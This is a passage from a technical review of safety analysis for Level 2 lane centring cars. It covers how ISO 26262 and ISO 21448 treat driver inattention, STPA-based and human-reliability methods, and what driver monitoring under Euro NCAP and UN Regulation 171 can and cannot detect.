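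ISO 26262 covers alterations to existing systems and lets companies tailor the safety work to each one. A company could reasonably decide that a small change in steering feel needs little work. It would then reconsider the controllability rating only if someone realised that the change might affect how closely drivers watch the road.

### Would cautious ratings be enough?

Analysts can avoid most of these difficulties by assuming that the driver is not watching the road. A fatal failure on a common type of road is then ASIL D, however attentive drivers are. The rating also remains valid if drivers become less attentive after a few months or an update, because C3 is already the worst controllability class. ISO's advice on cases of doubt and the US team's presumption of a disengaged driver both support this assumption.

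*Development and Validation of Functional Model of a Cruise Control System* (2016) warns that needlessly high ratings make safety tests more expensive, systems more complex, and development longer. It argues in part that the triggers of a hazardous event may be rare even if the driving situation is common. If the trigger is a fault, its rarity does not justify a lower rating, because exposure does not measure how often faults occur.

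Cautious ratings may also reduce the incentive to keep drivers attentive. Once a manufacturer has accepted C3 and paid for ASIL D hardware, getting its drivers to watch the road more closely does not improve the rating. Those drivers would still be safer, particularly from errors that involve no fault, but an ISO 26262 rating does not measure that benefit.

To be consistent, analysts would also have to look beyond lane centring. In *The Implicit Controllability Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) list actions that designers of ordinary cars expect from a driver, such as pressing hard on the brake pedal when power assistance fails, or controlling the car after a tyre bursts. They are mainly concerned with driverless cars, but a Level 2 driver who is reading messages may not do these things in time either. If the assumptions behind a component are not available,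 they recommend analysing how it could fail and treating defects reported in similar production cars as realistic possibilities.

### Can ISO 21448 or data from the road fill the gap?

Another reply is that over-reliance on a working system belongs under ISO 21448. This resolves much of the scope problem, and engineers can test for misuse. *Simulation-based Testing of Foreseeable Misuse by the Driver* (2025) describes how to recreate a misuse scenario in a driving simulator to check that drivers can notice, understand and act on information from the interface. It concerns highly automated driving, in which drivers may do other things until they have to intervene. Such a test can reveal that drivers misunderstand the system, but it is less useful for drivers who understand the system and still read text messages when they should be paying attention.

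ISO 21448 does not settle how to count inattention either. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) finds that the standard borrows the term "exposure" from ISO 26262 but uses it inconsistently. A note describes exposure as the probability of encountering triggering conditions, while the diagrams link it to scenarios in which the hazard can lead to harm. For a car that follows old lane markings towards a barrier, the first meaning suggests counting how often the car encounters such markings, and the second how often there is something to hit. Neither meaning makes clear where to count an inattentive driver. The Dutch team that studied mode confusion had similar trouble deciding whether mode confusion was a hazard or a trigger.

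The analyses under both standards also depend on how many drivers are watching the road when lane centring loses power or misreads the markings. If separate teams do the two analyses, they could easily assume different figures for the same car.

Of the three replies, only monitoring cars after their sale can detect changes in drivers' habits. ISO 21448 already requires some monitoring. According to Koopman and Widen, UL 4600 has more comprehensive mechanisms, because it allows for considerable uncertainty about safety that may remain when a vehicle enters service. It requires manufacturers to track safety performance indicators and use feedback from the road to reduce risks. However, UL 4600 is for autonomous vehicles, not Level 2 cars.

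A manufacturer could detect the change quickly if the invented figures from the takeover example held. If 10,000 cars each used the system for five hours a week, drivers would miss about 50 takeovers a week with the early version and about 150 with the improved version.

But the cars would have to record the missed takeovers, and often they can't. If lane centring mistakes an old marking for the current one, the software can't detect that the driver should have stepped in. The manufacturer might learn of the error only from a crash. It could instead measure attention directly, for instance with a camera, but it would still need to know how often inattentive drivers fail to react in order to assign a controllability class.

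### Proposals to change the definitions

Salay and colleagues recommend broadening the definition of a hazard in ISO 26262 to include harm from complex interactions between people and the vehicle, even when nothing has malfunctioned. They note that the standard also mentions a more general definition, "potential source of harm". Their proposal would allow analysts to list over-reliance as a separate entry in the hazard analysis.

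Over-reliance is hard to score because an ASIL concerns faults, and complacency with a working system involves none. An "ASIL D" for complacency would have little meaning unless the standard also specified measures for it, such as a limit on how long a driver may look away. Salay and colleagues published their paper before ISO 21448 existed, and ISO has since addressed part of their concern with that separate standard rather than by changing the definition of a hazard.

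#### Safety as a set of constraints

Koopman and Widen propose a more fundamental change: defining acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints throughout a system's life, of which a limit on risk is only one. Other constraints could forbid a particular behaviour or an unacceptable pattern of harm. The definition of a loss would explicitly apply no matter who is to blame.

They also want safety to cover enforcing a system's limits. For example, a system designed for motorways should deal with a driver who tries to use it on a road with cross traffic. They want to change the definitions, rather than just interpret the old ones more broadly, because companies focused on compliance have a strong incentive to choose the cheapest interpretation, and the choice between exposure and controllability lets them do so.

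The proposal would help because a manufacturer could adopt the constraint that lane centring must not continue normally for a driver who has stopped supervising, without first finding a malfunction, and would have to keep checking that constraint after the car's release. But somebody would still have to decide how much inattention is acceptable and how to measure it. The proposed definitions also allow a safety case, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, to leave human operators to enforce operating limits "when appropriate". A manufacturer of a Level 2 system could use that wording to make drivers responsible for enforcing limits on their own behaviour.

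Koopman and Widen wrote mainly about driverless vehicles, although some of their examples involve supervised systems. They describe their definitions as the start of a discussion and accept that it might be appropriate to keep narrower terms in ISO 26262.

#### Transferability and predictability

Shinde and colleagues keep the structure of ISO 26262 and add to its idea of controllability. In their June 2026 proposal, analysts grade a driverless car's *transferability*, its ability to switch to a backup system in time, from T0 (best) to T3. They grade its *predictability* to other road users from P0 (best) to P3. The combined class is

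C = min(3, T + penalty)

where the penalty is 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A car with a fairly reliable backup (T1) whose movements are sometimes hard to anticipate (P2) would therefore be in class C2.

Shinde and colleagues call the formula illustrative and say that its result supplements the normal controllability class without replacing it. However, they also feed the result into the ASIL table, so its exact role is unclear. They forbid counting the same backup system twice, once to improve controllability and again as a safety measure that satisfies the resulting ASIL.

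The proposal does not change the rating of a Level 2 system, because it leaves controllability at Levels 0 to 2 as it is. However, its check on manufacturers' claims could be useful there. Shinde and colleagues compare the transferability class that a manufacturer claims from the design with the class that test evidence supports under stated conditions. If the tested class is two or more classes worse, they consider the claim unsupported unless the manufacturer changes the design or the conditions of use.

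Analysts could make the same comparison for drivers, although Shinde and colleagues do not suggest it. A manufacturer might claim C1 for a lane centring system designed for an attentive driver. If a trial with people who had used the system for three months showed that fewer than 90% could control a failure, the evidence would support only C3. The manufacturer would have to state how long the participants had used the system and which software version they had, and repeat the trial if an update was likely to change how much drivers relied on the system.

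## Which methods analyse the driver as part of the system?

Several methods analyse the driver as part of the system, not only as the person who responds when the electronics fail. STPA is the best established of these in the car industry, and the US lane centring team used it alongside its guidewords. Analysts can use STPA to work out why a driver might fail to steer, but not how often. Simulation and human reliability analysis can estimate how often, but they need data on ordinary drivers that mostly do not exist.

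### STPA on the motorway bend

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed STPA, which has four steps. Analysts could apply them, for example, to a Level 2 car whose lane centring loses power on a motorway bend.

The analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, in this case death and injury, and the hazards that could lead to them. One hazard is a moving car that nobody is steering. The analysts also decide what counts as part of the system. They include the driver because otherwise they could examine the signals the driver receives but not how the driver interprets them.

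Next they draw a control structure, a diagram that shows who controls what and what information comes back. The driver, at the top, can switch lane centring on or off and turn the steering wheel. Lane centring commands the steering motor. Information returns to the driver through the dashboard, warning sounds, the feel of the wheel and the view of the road.

Every controller in the diagram needs a model of what it controls. For lane centring, this is a set of variables such as the car's distance from the lane markings. For the driver, it is a mental model, which might include these beliefs:

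- lane centring is on
- it can handle this bend
- a chime will sound if it stops.

The driver's belief that lane centring is on becomes false as soon as the control module loses power, but the driver's belief about the chime may have been false from the start.

The analysts then ask how each control action could be dangerous, using STPA's four standard prompts. The table applies these prompts to the driver's steering.

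| Prompt | Unsafe control action |
|---|---|
| The action is missing | The driver does not steer when lane centring has dropped out in a bend |
| The action itself is dangerous | The driver steers towards the next lane when the car is already on the right path |
| The timing or order is wrong | The driver steers only after the car has entered the next lane |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | The driver corrects the path, then lets go although lane centring is still off |

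The last step is to look for causes. To explain why the driver does not steer, the analysts follow the information from the car to the driver and his response back to the car. They might find these causes:

- The car gives no signal, because the module that lost power also controlled the warning.
- The car gives a signal, but the driver is reading a message and misses it.
- The driver sees an icon disappear but does not know what it means.
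- The driver notices the car running wide but expects lane centring to correct it, as it always has.
- The driver understands what has happened but has a cup in one hand and steers too late.

None of these causes requires a second fault, and each suggests a different remedy. For the missing signal, engineers could require a sound or vibration from a device that does not share lane centring's power supply. On the example bend, the outer wheels reach the lane marking after about 1.25 seconds, and drivers may need about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning. That leaves just over half a second for the warning to start and the car to respond to the steering. A reasonable requirement might be to start the warning within 0.3 seconds of any loss of lane centring that the driver did not request.

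Such a warning would help a driver who is watching but confused, and perhaps one who has glanced away. It would not help a driver who needs ten seconds to start paying attention again, so the analysts would need another requirement, such as backup steering.

These four steps do not produce a rating. In *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture*, Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues (2017) compared the vocabulary of STPA with that of ISO 26262 and found that STPA has no equivalent of the ASIL, so they combine the two. Analysts use STPA to list the hazards, rate them in the usual way under ISO 26262, and return to STPA to find the causes. In a project at the car supplier Continental, the team identified 24 types of accident, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. These figures indicate how much material STPA can generate, but they do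 not measure how well it deals with drivers, because the vehicle was fully automated.

STPA also suits hazards that involve no fault. *Missing no Interaction* applies it to such hazards in automated driving and notes that, without STPA, engineers look for overlooked interactions mostly by brainstorming.

Whether a driver's misunderstanding is treated as a hazard or a cause depends on which losses the analysts choose. *A risk model and analysis method for the psychological safety of human and autonomous vehicles interaction* (2024) counts stress and loss of trust in the car as losses, and therefore lists a driver's misinterpretation of information as a hazard. If the loss is injury, the same misinterpretation is better treated as a cause. Counting loss of trust as a loss could also mislead an analysis of over-reliance, because a driver who trusts the car a little less may supervise it better.

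### Who does the task, who monitors it and who keeps it safe?

Control structures for real cars can become complicated. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid (2020) point out in *An Enhanced Vehicle Control Model for Assessing Highly Automated Driving Safety* that the control structure in the US lane centring study has 26 elements. They propose a simpler diagram that analysts can reuse for different systems.

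One method starts from a diagram by MISRA, a British industry consortium, in which the driver is always in control and aware of the situation. It replaces the single box for the driver with three levels of control, taken from a model that the psychologist John Michon published in 1985.

| Level | Examples | Time scale |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | Planning a route, responding to heavy traffic | Long, with no need for an immediate response |
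| Manoeuvring | Following another car, negotiating a junction | Seconds |
| Control | Steering, braking, accelerating | Milliseconds |

A person or a machine can perform the tasks at each level. The diagram also shows how each of them senses and interprets the road, which is useful because their interpretations can differ. If a car cuts in from the next lane, an attentive driver often anticipates this and slows down early, while adaptive cruise control may not brake until the other car is well into the lane.

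For each driving task, Monkhouse and colleagues ask who performs it, who monitors it and who is responsible for its safety. By "responsible" they mean able to notice that a situation is becoming unsafe and to act, not legally liable. With adaptive cruise control and lane centring, the system steers, the driver and the system both monitor the steering, and the driver is responsible for its safety even though she is not performing it. In bends sharper than a gentle motorway curve, the driver has all three roles.

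Monkhouse and colleagues tried the model on paper with three systems: adaptive cruise control, the same system with lane centring, and a traffic jam assistant. The traffic jam assistant affected eight of the 26 groups of driving tasks they considered. They had taken these tasks from an existing list for manual driving, and the exercise showed that it lacked three tasks that automation creates:

- using the automation appropriately
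- monitoring it
- resuming control of the car's direction.

Adding these tasks allows the analysis to include over-reliance. A driver who reads messages is failing to monitor the automation, even if the car stays in its lane and nothing has malfunctioned.

Automation is harder to monitor in some cars than in others. Monkhouse and colleagues found that Audi sold a traffic jam assistant on its Q2 and Q7, but only the Q7's version could follow a line of cars around a stationary object. A driver who moves from a Q7 to a Q2 could easily expect too much of the assistant. In *Considering human/machine interactions*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf describe the same problem with rented and borrowed cars, where drivers may leave tasks to the automation out of habit.

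Monkhouse and colleagues class the traffic jam assistant as Level 3 but write that its driver must remain vigilant, although the SAE definition does not require a Level 3 driver to monitor the road. They acknowledge that their model does not represent time, so analysts could miss hazards caused by a driver responding too late.

### Monkhouse's method for shared control

Monkhouse later turned the diagram into a full method. Her doctoral thesis at the University of York, *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes* (2022), demonstrates the method on Alfa Romeo's Highway Assist System. This Level 2 system for multi-lane roads requires the driver to keep a light hold on the wheel.

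The analysis first divides the driving tasks between the system and the driver. While the system is on, it maintains the speed, keeps the car in its lane and follows other vehicles. The driver is mainly responsible for avoiding obstacles and for right-of-way decisions, including changing lanes when a lane ends. The driver must also watch the surroundings and judge whether the conditions suit the system.

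Monkhouse then uses her earlier diagram as the control structure and looks for actions that both the driver and the system can influence, which here are steering and slowing down. Concentrating on these shared actions keeps the analysis manageable. She finds eight unsafe control actions for steering and ten for slowing down. In one, the driver steers around an object while lane centring pulls the car back towards the middle of the lane. In another, the car slows sharply with a vehicle close behind.

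To find the causes, Monkhouse adds questions to those of ordinary STPA. Some concern the driver's mental model, for example whether it is incomplete or out of date. Others ask whether the driver might choose the wrong action or have too little time. These questions lead her to several scenarios for the steering:

- The driver sees an object far ahead, feels the steering wheel move and wrongly assumes that the system is steering around it.
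- An inattentive driver notices the car leaving its lane and steers so hard that it becomes unstable.
- The driver moves the wheel by accident, and the system treats this as an override and switches off.
- The system cannot recognise red lane markings because its developers trained it only on white and yellow ones.

The accidental override closely resembles the 111 Tesla crashes in which drivers apparently switched off Autopilot's steering without meaning to. Monkhouse derives two requirements from the override. Designers must specify how hard and for how long a driver has to steer to cancel the system, and the car must always make it obvious whether the system is steering.

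The thesis does not give a value for the steering force needed for an override. A high threshold would prevent accidental overrides but make it harder for a driver to steer around an obstacle in an emergency. One way to ease this trade-off is to let lane centring pause while the driver steers and then resume, as it did in the other manufacturers' cars that NHTSA compared with Tesla's.

Concentrating on shared actions also leaves out decisions that the driver makes alone. Switching the system on is one of these, so it is not among the two actions that Monkhouse analyses further in this example. Yet some of the fatal Autopilot crashes began with a driver using the system on a road with cross traffic. The list of driving tasks does include judging the conditions, but an analyst would have to remember to treat switching on as a separate control action.

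Monkhouse herself evaluated the method on driver assistance, partial automation and conditional automation, and evaluated it on a highly automated vehicle with engineers from the British company Oxbotica. She considers these case studies a proof of concept and says that practitioners still need to test the method in product development. The case studies show that she could find plausible causes with the method, but they do not show that other engineers would find the same causes, or that they would miss those causes with ordinary STPA.

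### Following the signals between car and driver

STPA starts from control actions. Researchers at RISE, a Swedish research institute, instead start from the exchange of signals when a car and a driver hand over control. They developed their method in ESPLANADE, a project with Volvo Cars and other companies that ran from 2017 to 2020. In the project's final report, Warg (2020), in *ESPLANADE*, describes three hazards of a handover:

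- *Mode confusion*: the driver and the system disagree about who is driving.
- *Unfair transition*: one of them has to take control without being prepared and able to drive.
- *Stuck in transition*: one of them fails to complete the handover for so long that the driving suffers.

A driver who is reading a message when lane centring fails faces an unfair transition. The BMW driver whose accelerator had no effect was briefly stuck in transition.

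*Towards Safety Analysis of Interactions Between Human Users and Automated Driving Systems* (Warg, Ursing and colleagues, 2020) describes how to look for problems with handing over control before a car is built. The designers propose a protocol, which is the sequence of signals and actions by which control passes between the driver and the system. The analysts draw it as a diagram with the driver on one side, the system on the other, and the display and controls between them. They include the possible time intervals because a correct signal can arrive too late.

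The analysts then look for points where the driver's understanding of the handover could differ from the state the system has registered. Starting from each point, they draw a cause-consequence diagram that branches on whether each following step succeeds or fails. For every failed step, they draw a fault tree that works backwards to the combinations of component failures and human errors that could have caused it. If the remaining risk is too high, the designers change the protocol and repeat the analysis.

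A small fault tree with invented numbers shows what this adds. Suppose a driver fails to learn that the system has stopped steering if any one of four things happens:

| Failure | Probability |
|---|---|
| The system does not send the signal | 0.01% |
| The display does not show it | 0.01% |
| The driver does not notice it | 5% |
| The driver notices it but misunderstands it | 2% |

If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is about 6.9%. Perfect electronics would reduce it by only 0.02 percentage points, so an analysis of the electronics alone would leave out nearly all of the risk. Halving the share of drivers who miss the signal would reduce it to about 4.5%.

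Analysts must also decide how many mistakes a driver might make in a row. Johansson, Nilsson and Larsson (2017), in *Safe Transitions Between a Driver and an Automated Driving System*, derive requirements for the display and controls assuming one, two or more driver failures. For example, if a single button press hands control to the driver, she can take control accidentally with one slip. If she must also hold the wheel, an accidental handover requires two slips. But extra steps give her more opportunities to get stuck, as TNO found with similar interaction diagrams in the BMW.

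The method has a basic limitation for Level 2 because the Swedish team developed it for Level 4, where either the driver or the system is responsible for driving at any given time and control passes between them through a defined procedure. A Level 2 driver is always responsible, and there may be no event at which he stops supervising, so the diagram would not show gradual over-reliance.

The method was later named human interaction safety analysis. *Human interaction safety analysis (HISA)*, a description from the VALU3S research project on verification methods, lists the method's coverage of electronic faults and human errors in one analysis as an advantage. The disadvantages it lists include low technical maturity, no dedicated software and a lack of application to real use cases.

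The ESPLANADE project also proposed an alternative to the risk classes of ISO 26262. Instead of rating severity, exposure and controllability, a manufacturer would set a maximum acceptable frequency for incidents of each severity, and every type of incident would count towards these limits. Manufacturers who applied this to Level 2 would no longer have to decide whether to count inattention as exposure or controllability, because only the resulting incidents would matter. They would still have to predict how many incidents inattentive drivers would cause.

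### A test of over-reliance on emergency braking

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Validating Foreseeable Misuse in Safety of the Intended Functionality*, try to make that kind of prediction. They argue that ISO 21448 gives too little concrete guidance on validating misuse scenarios, and they link four kinds of work to the relevant clauses of the standard:

1. Analysts use STPA to describe how the misuse could lead to harm.
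2. They estimate the risk with a numerical simulation.
3. They check the scenario in a detailed simulation.
4. They test it with real people at the controls of a driving simulator, known as a driver-in-the-loop experiment.

Their example is a driver who relies on automatic emergency braking at high speed, where the designers deliberately prevented it from intervening. The system is therefore working as intended when it does not brake.

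The initial numerical analysis suggested that the risk was just within the acceptance criteria. After applying the whole framework, Kang and colleagues concluded that significant safety risks could remain even though the system worked as designed.

A design that only just meets its collision limit can fail if an assumption about drivers is slightly wrong. In an invented example, cars come upon a stopped vehicle at high speed 10 times per million kilometres, 2% of drivers are relying on the emergency braking at that moment, and 40% of those drivers brake too late. This gives 0.08 collisions per million kilometres, which is within a limit of 0.1. If 3% of drivers rely on the system, the figure rises to 0.12 and the design fails, even though its brakes and sensors are the same.

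A driver-in-the-loop experiment can measure how many people brake too late once they are relying on the system, but it is much harder to find out in a simulator how many owners will come to rely on it. Kang and colleagues suggest adaptive displays and alerts that take account of the situation to reduce the risk. The same sequence of tests could help compare such alerts, and a comparison depends less on knowing the exact share of drivers who over-rely on the system.

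### Can analysts calculate the probability of a driver's error?

Human reliability analysis estimates the probability of human error. Engineers developed much of it for nuclear power stations, where they needed to know how likely operators were to misread an alarm or skip a step. Most versions use *performance-shaping factors*, conditions that make errors more or less likely, such as stress, fatigue, training and the design of the display.

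In SPAR-H, a 2005 method for the US nuclear regulator, the analyst starts with a base probability of 1% that a person will fail to diagnose a problem. The analyst then multiplies it by a number for each factor that affects the person's performance, such as 2 for high stress or 10 for a poorly designed display.

Suppose an analyst uses these numbers for a driver who has to work out that lane centring has stopped. High stress alone gives a failure probability of 1% × 2 = 2%. If the analyst also judges the display to be poor, the probability rises to 20%. That judgement changes the ISO 26262 controllability class from C2 to C3 and, for a potentially fatal event on a common type of road, raises the rating from ASIL C to ASIL D.

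Simple multiplication can also give impossible results. Low experience has a multiplier of 10, and adding it to the example gives a probability of 200%. When three or more factors are unfavourable, SPAR-H therefore uses a correction:

P = bM / (b(M − 1) + 1)

where b is the base probability and M is the product of the multipliers. With b = 0.01 and M = 200, P is about 67%. The correction keeps the answer below 100%, but it does not make the multipliers any more suitable for drivers.

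In *Exploring Performance-Shaping Factors for Human-Autonomy Teams in Automated Driving System Operations*, Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues (2024) examine which factors from this tradition could apply to a driver and a Level 3 system. They use a model of nuclear control room crews that divides a task into taking in information, deciding and acting. They treat the driver and the automation as a team and look for a machine counterpart to each human factor. Some of their factors are shown below.

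| Factor | In the driver | In the automation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | How the driver divides attention between the task and the surroundings | How the designers divide computing resources between tasks |
| Physical and mental state | Alertness, fatigue, impairment | Condition of the sensors, available power and memory |
| Knowledge and experience | Understanding of the system from using it | Range of training data and amount of testing |
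| Load from other tasks | Phone use and other activities | Competition from software that is not critical to safety |
| Risk tolerance | Attitude to danger | Safety margins in the driving software |

This checklist is useful, and analysts could also use most of it at Level 2. Correa-Jullian and colleagues review possible factors and discuss future data collection, but they do not supply multipliers for drivers.

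The nuclear figures are a poor substitute because drivers lack the support that plant operators have. Correa-Jullian and colleagues observe that drivers are unlikely to receive any specific training and rely almost entirely on their own experience and tolerance of risk. Plant operators also usually have more time to respond than the second or so available on the motorway bend.

Existing driver studies do not fill the gap. An attention factor cannot explain why more than a quarter of Volvo's test-track drivers crashed while all of BMW's drivers corrected the drift, because the drivers in both studies were looking ahead. Bloomfield and colleagues cite health care research in which people made errors caused by automation even when they were vigilant and said they did not trust it.

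Novakazi and colleagues traced misuse to drivers' preconceptions after observing only 16 people. A study of that size can identify a factor worth including in the analysis, but it is too small to determine whether the factor doubles the error rate or multiplies it by ten.

Measuring even one multiplier would take a large trial. Suppose 5% of drivers miss a silent failure with a good display and 10% miss it with a poor one. Researchers would need about 430 drivers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. They might need separate trials for fatigue, experience and phone use, and would also have to test combinations, because the factors affect one another. For example, a clearer display might make drivers trust the system more and watch the road less.

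The results could also go out of date. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that models of driver behaviour become less accurate as people adapt to automation, and that drivers differ in personality, driving style and culture. For now, human reliability analysis can help engineers decide which conditions to investigate and perhaps which of two displays is better, but it cannot support a claim that 99% of ordinary drivers will control a particular failure.

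### Would two analysts reach the same answer?

The methods suit different parts of the problem. The last column of the table is inferred from how much each method leaves to the analyst's judgement.

| Method | What analysts can find | What they can quantify | Likely agreement between analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | Unsafe actions by driver or system, with or without a fault | Nothing without another method | Good on unsafe actions, weaker on their causes |
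| Monkhouse's method | Conflicts and misunderstandings where driver and system share an action | Nothing without another method | Depends on whether they divide the driving tasks in the same way |
| Warg and colleagues' interaction sequences | Missed, late or misunderstood signals during a handover | Probabilities, if data exist for the fault tree | Fairly good if they start from the same protocol |
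| Kang and colleagues' framework | The consequences of a chosen kind of misuse | Risk in that scenario | Good on the calculation, weaker on assumptions about drivers |
| Human reliability analysis | Conditions that make errors more likely | Error probabilities | Weak without multipliers based on drivers |

Some sources show signs of this disagreement. Monkhouse and colleagues decided that adaptive cruise control can monitor its own speed without much help from the driver, but acknowledge that one could argue for treating all such monitoring as shared. An analyst who took that view would mark more tasks as shared and could end up analysing more control actions. Correa-Jullian and colleagues describe lower variability and more reproducible results as aims of newer methods in human reliability analysis.

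Analysts who agree on the causes may still disagree on the rating. In *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) try to make the ratings of automated systems more objective. For controllability, an objective criterion might be the time before the car leaves its lane. Two analysts can calculate that time from the speed and the bend and get the same result. But they also need a figure for how long drivers take to respond, and they could still choose very different values.

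A proper comparison would give several teams the same Level 2 design and have each team use one method without seeing the others' results. The organisers could count the causes the teams had in common and check the lists against problems that later appeared on the road. The second check is important because teams that all assume the driver is watching the road may all wrongly rate a loss of lane centring as ASIL B.

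## Can driver monitoring and approval rules keep the driver attentive?

Driver monitoring can interrupt a long look away from the road and stop the car if the driver never responds. But it cannot show whether a driver who is looking ahead is thinking about the traffic, and the warnings regulators require come too late to help when lane centring fails in a bend. Monitoring is therefore a weak basis for a low ASIL. A United Nations regulation and a new Chinese standard require monitoring in cars with partial automation, while the United States relies mainly on investigations and recalls.

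### What each sensor can and cannot detect

Many cars check whether the driver is holding the wheel with the torque sensor in their power steering, which measures how hard the driver is twisting the steering column. A hand usually adds a little uneven force, which the software uses to detect that somebody is holding the wheel. A weight hung on the wheel can produce the same signal, and the sensor may miss a relaxed hand. Drivers in the month-long Tesla trial often got alerts with a hand on the wheel because, as Quartz explains, they were not moving it enough for the sensor to detect.

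Capacitive detection uses an electrode under the covering of the steering wheel rim. A hand on the rim changes the capacitance, so the car can register a light touch without any steering force. Thick gloves can prevent detection, and some conductive objects can register as a hand. Like a torque sensor, the electrode can't detect where the driver is looking.

To track the driver's gaze, the car needs a camera facing the driver, usually with infrared light so that it works at night. Software locates the head and eyes and estimates where the driver is looking. Euro NCAP, the European consumer programme for rating car safety, distinguishes "owl" movements, in which the driver turns the head, from "lizard" movements, in which mainly the eyes move. A system that tracks only the head can miss a driver who lowers only their eyes to look at a phone.

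Under Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a camera-based monitoring system earns points only if it works with face masks, beards, lightly tinted glasses and all skin tones, in bright sun and near darkness. It is allowed to stop working if the driver wears dark sunglasses, a hat or thick eyelash make-up, or rests a hand on top of the wheel, as long as the car informs the driver within ten seconds.

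The harder phone tests include a phone held in front of the instruments or to one side of the view through the windscreen, but not straight ahead. So a car could probably pass them and still miss a phone held at the top of the wheel, as in the Philadelphia crash.

None of these sensors measures attention itself. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which administers international vehicle regulations, acknowledges in *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) that monitoring systems look for physical signs of disengagement and are "currently not capable of directly assessing cognitive disengagement". Many of the drivers who crashed on Volvo's test track would have passed a gaze check, since they were looking at the object they hit.

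### From a warning to a controlled stop

Regulation 171, which came into force in September 2024, covers "driver control assistance systems", the UN's term for Level 2. The original text requires the car to monitor both the driver's hands and eyes, and sets the latest time for each warning. The times in the table start when the driver looks away or lets go of the wheel, and apply at speeds above 10 km/h.

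| Stage | Driver looks away | Driver lets go of the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 5 seconds | 5 seconds, or 10 if the car can confirm that the driver is watching the road |
| Stronger request, with sound or vibration | 8 seconds | 15 or 20 seconds |
| Instruction to take control immediately | 13 seconds | No separate limit |
| Start of a controlled stop | 18 seconds | 25 or 30 seconds |

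The car keeps steering while it slows to a stop. If it can propose or start lane changes, it must also be able to change lanes during a stop on a motorway, so that it can reach a slower or emergency lane where that is safe. This is a clear improvement on older systems that switched off when the driver was inattentive.

The sequence suits a driver who has fallen asleep or lost consciousness on a straight road, but it does little for one who glances at a message just before lane centring loses power. On the example bend, the outer wheels reach the lane marking after about 1.25 seconds. The first warning for looking away may come only after five seconds, when a car at 120 km/h has travelled 167 metres. The controlled stop may not begin until the car has travelled 600 metres, and it requires working steering, which the fault may have disabled.

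Monitoring can therefore help in such a failure only indirectly, by making drivers look away less often or for less time beforehand.

### The railway alerter

Railways faced a similar problem long before carmakers did. An alerter in a train's cab gives a light or sound signal if the driver has not touched the controls for a while. If the driver doesn't respond by pressing a button or moving a control, it applies the brakes.

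The alerter on a train works well if the driver has collapsed. But the driver always resets it the same way, whatever is on the track ahead, so resetting it can become a reflex. Train drivers learned to do it while half asleep, which is why the US lane centring team doubted that force on a steering wheel was enough evidence that a driver was engaged.

Nudging a steering wheel can become the same kind of reflex. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, warned that drivers can learn that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", according to Quartz. A gaze camera is better because it requires drivers to look at the road, which is part of driving. But drivers can learn to glance at the road too briefly to take anything in. In Ford's system, a glance of 0.2 seconds was normally enough to restart the count.

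A drowsy driver also has less time to recover in a car than in a train. Rails keep the train on its path while the driver wakes up, but a car without lane centring leaves its lane in a second or two.

### Which integrity level does the monitor need?

Suppose a manufacturer rates loss of lane centring as ASIL B because its monitor keeps drivers attentive, but would rate it ASIL D without the monitor. The lower rating depends on the monitor, so the monitor needs its own integrity level.

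If the monitor is part of the lane centring system, analysts cannot count it when they rate the hazard under ISO 26262. They would rate the failure ASIL D and treat the monitor as one of the measures against it. The standard lets engineers divide a requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, which is called ASIL decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can be split into two ASIL B requirements, which would suggest ASIL B for both lane centring and the monitor.

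However, decomposition requires each element to be able to meet the requirement alone. A monitor can only prompt the driver, who has no ASIL, and cannot steer the car round a bend itself.

The US government's lane centring study supports a higher level. A faulty attention sensor can cause an improper transition of control, which is rated ASIL D when the driver is disengaged. The sensor's requirements would also be ASIL D unless engineers could justify dividing that rating. ASIL B therefore looks like the minimum for a monitor that supports a B rating, and a camera developed to QM for the entertainment system would be inadequate.

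UNECE Regulation 171 requires failures to remain controllable, allowing for the driver's reaction time, and lists driver monitoring among the strategies a manufacturer may use for this. An approval authority could therefore count a monitor toward controllability even though analysts had to ignore it when they rated the same failure under ISO 26262.

### How missed detections and false alarms affect the rating

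A driver monitor developed to a high ASIL can still miss a phone at the top of the steering wheel. This is a performance insufficiency under ISO 21448, and it can undermine the B rating even if the electronics never fail.

The ASIL B rating assumes C1, which means more than 99% of drivers would control the failure. Suppose a perfect monitor warns after five seconds and the driver always looks back immediately. If she looks away for five seconds once a minute, she spends about 8% of the time not watching. If nobody who is looking away could steer in time, controllability is C2 and the rating is ASIL C. To stay within the 1% that C1 permits, she could look away for five seconds only once every 500 seconds. A monitor with this threshold can help justify C2, but C1 would require drivers to look away much less than the monitor allows.

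Missed detections make this worse, because no warning interrupts the driver's inattention. If a monitor detects 19 five-second glances away from the road in an hour of driving but misses one two-minute spell with a phone, it has detected 95% of the episodes but less than half of the driver's inattentive time. A supplier that reports only the share of episodes detected could make its monitor look much more useful than it is.

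False alarms weaken the claim less directly, because a driver who gets many of them may start to ignore the warnings. Suppose the monitor makes 1,000 checks and the driver is inattentive during 50 of them. If it detects 90% of those cases, it gives 45 justified warnings. If it also warns in 5% of the other 950 checks, it gives about 48 false ones, so more than half of its warnings would be false.

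Engineers can reduce false alarms by setting the monitor to warn only after a longer delay or on stronger evidence, but it then misses more real lapses. A manufacturer that wants to rely on the monitor in a hazard analysis would need both error rates, measured with ordinary owners and in conditions such as low sun, and the duration of the missed lapses.

### Does monitoring change what drivers do?

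The available trials show that monitoring changes how drivers respond to warnings, but they provide much weaker evidence that it makes drivers better at supervising the automation.

Volvo's test-track experiment is the closest to a direct test. Its reminders improved drivers' visible attention but did not prevent the crashes. The Munich simulator study cannot show what effect its warnings had, because no group drove without them.

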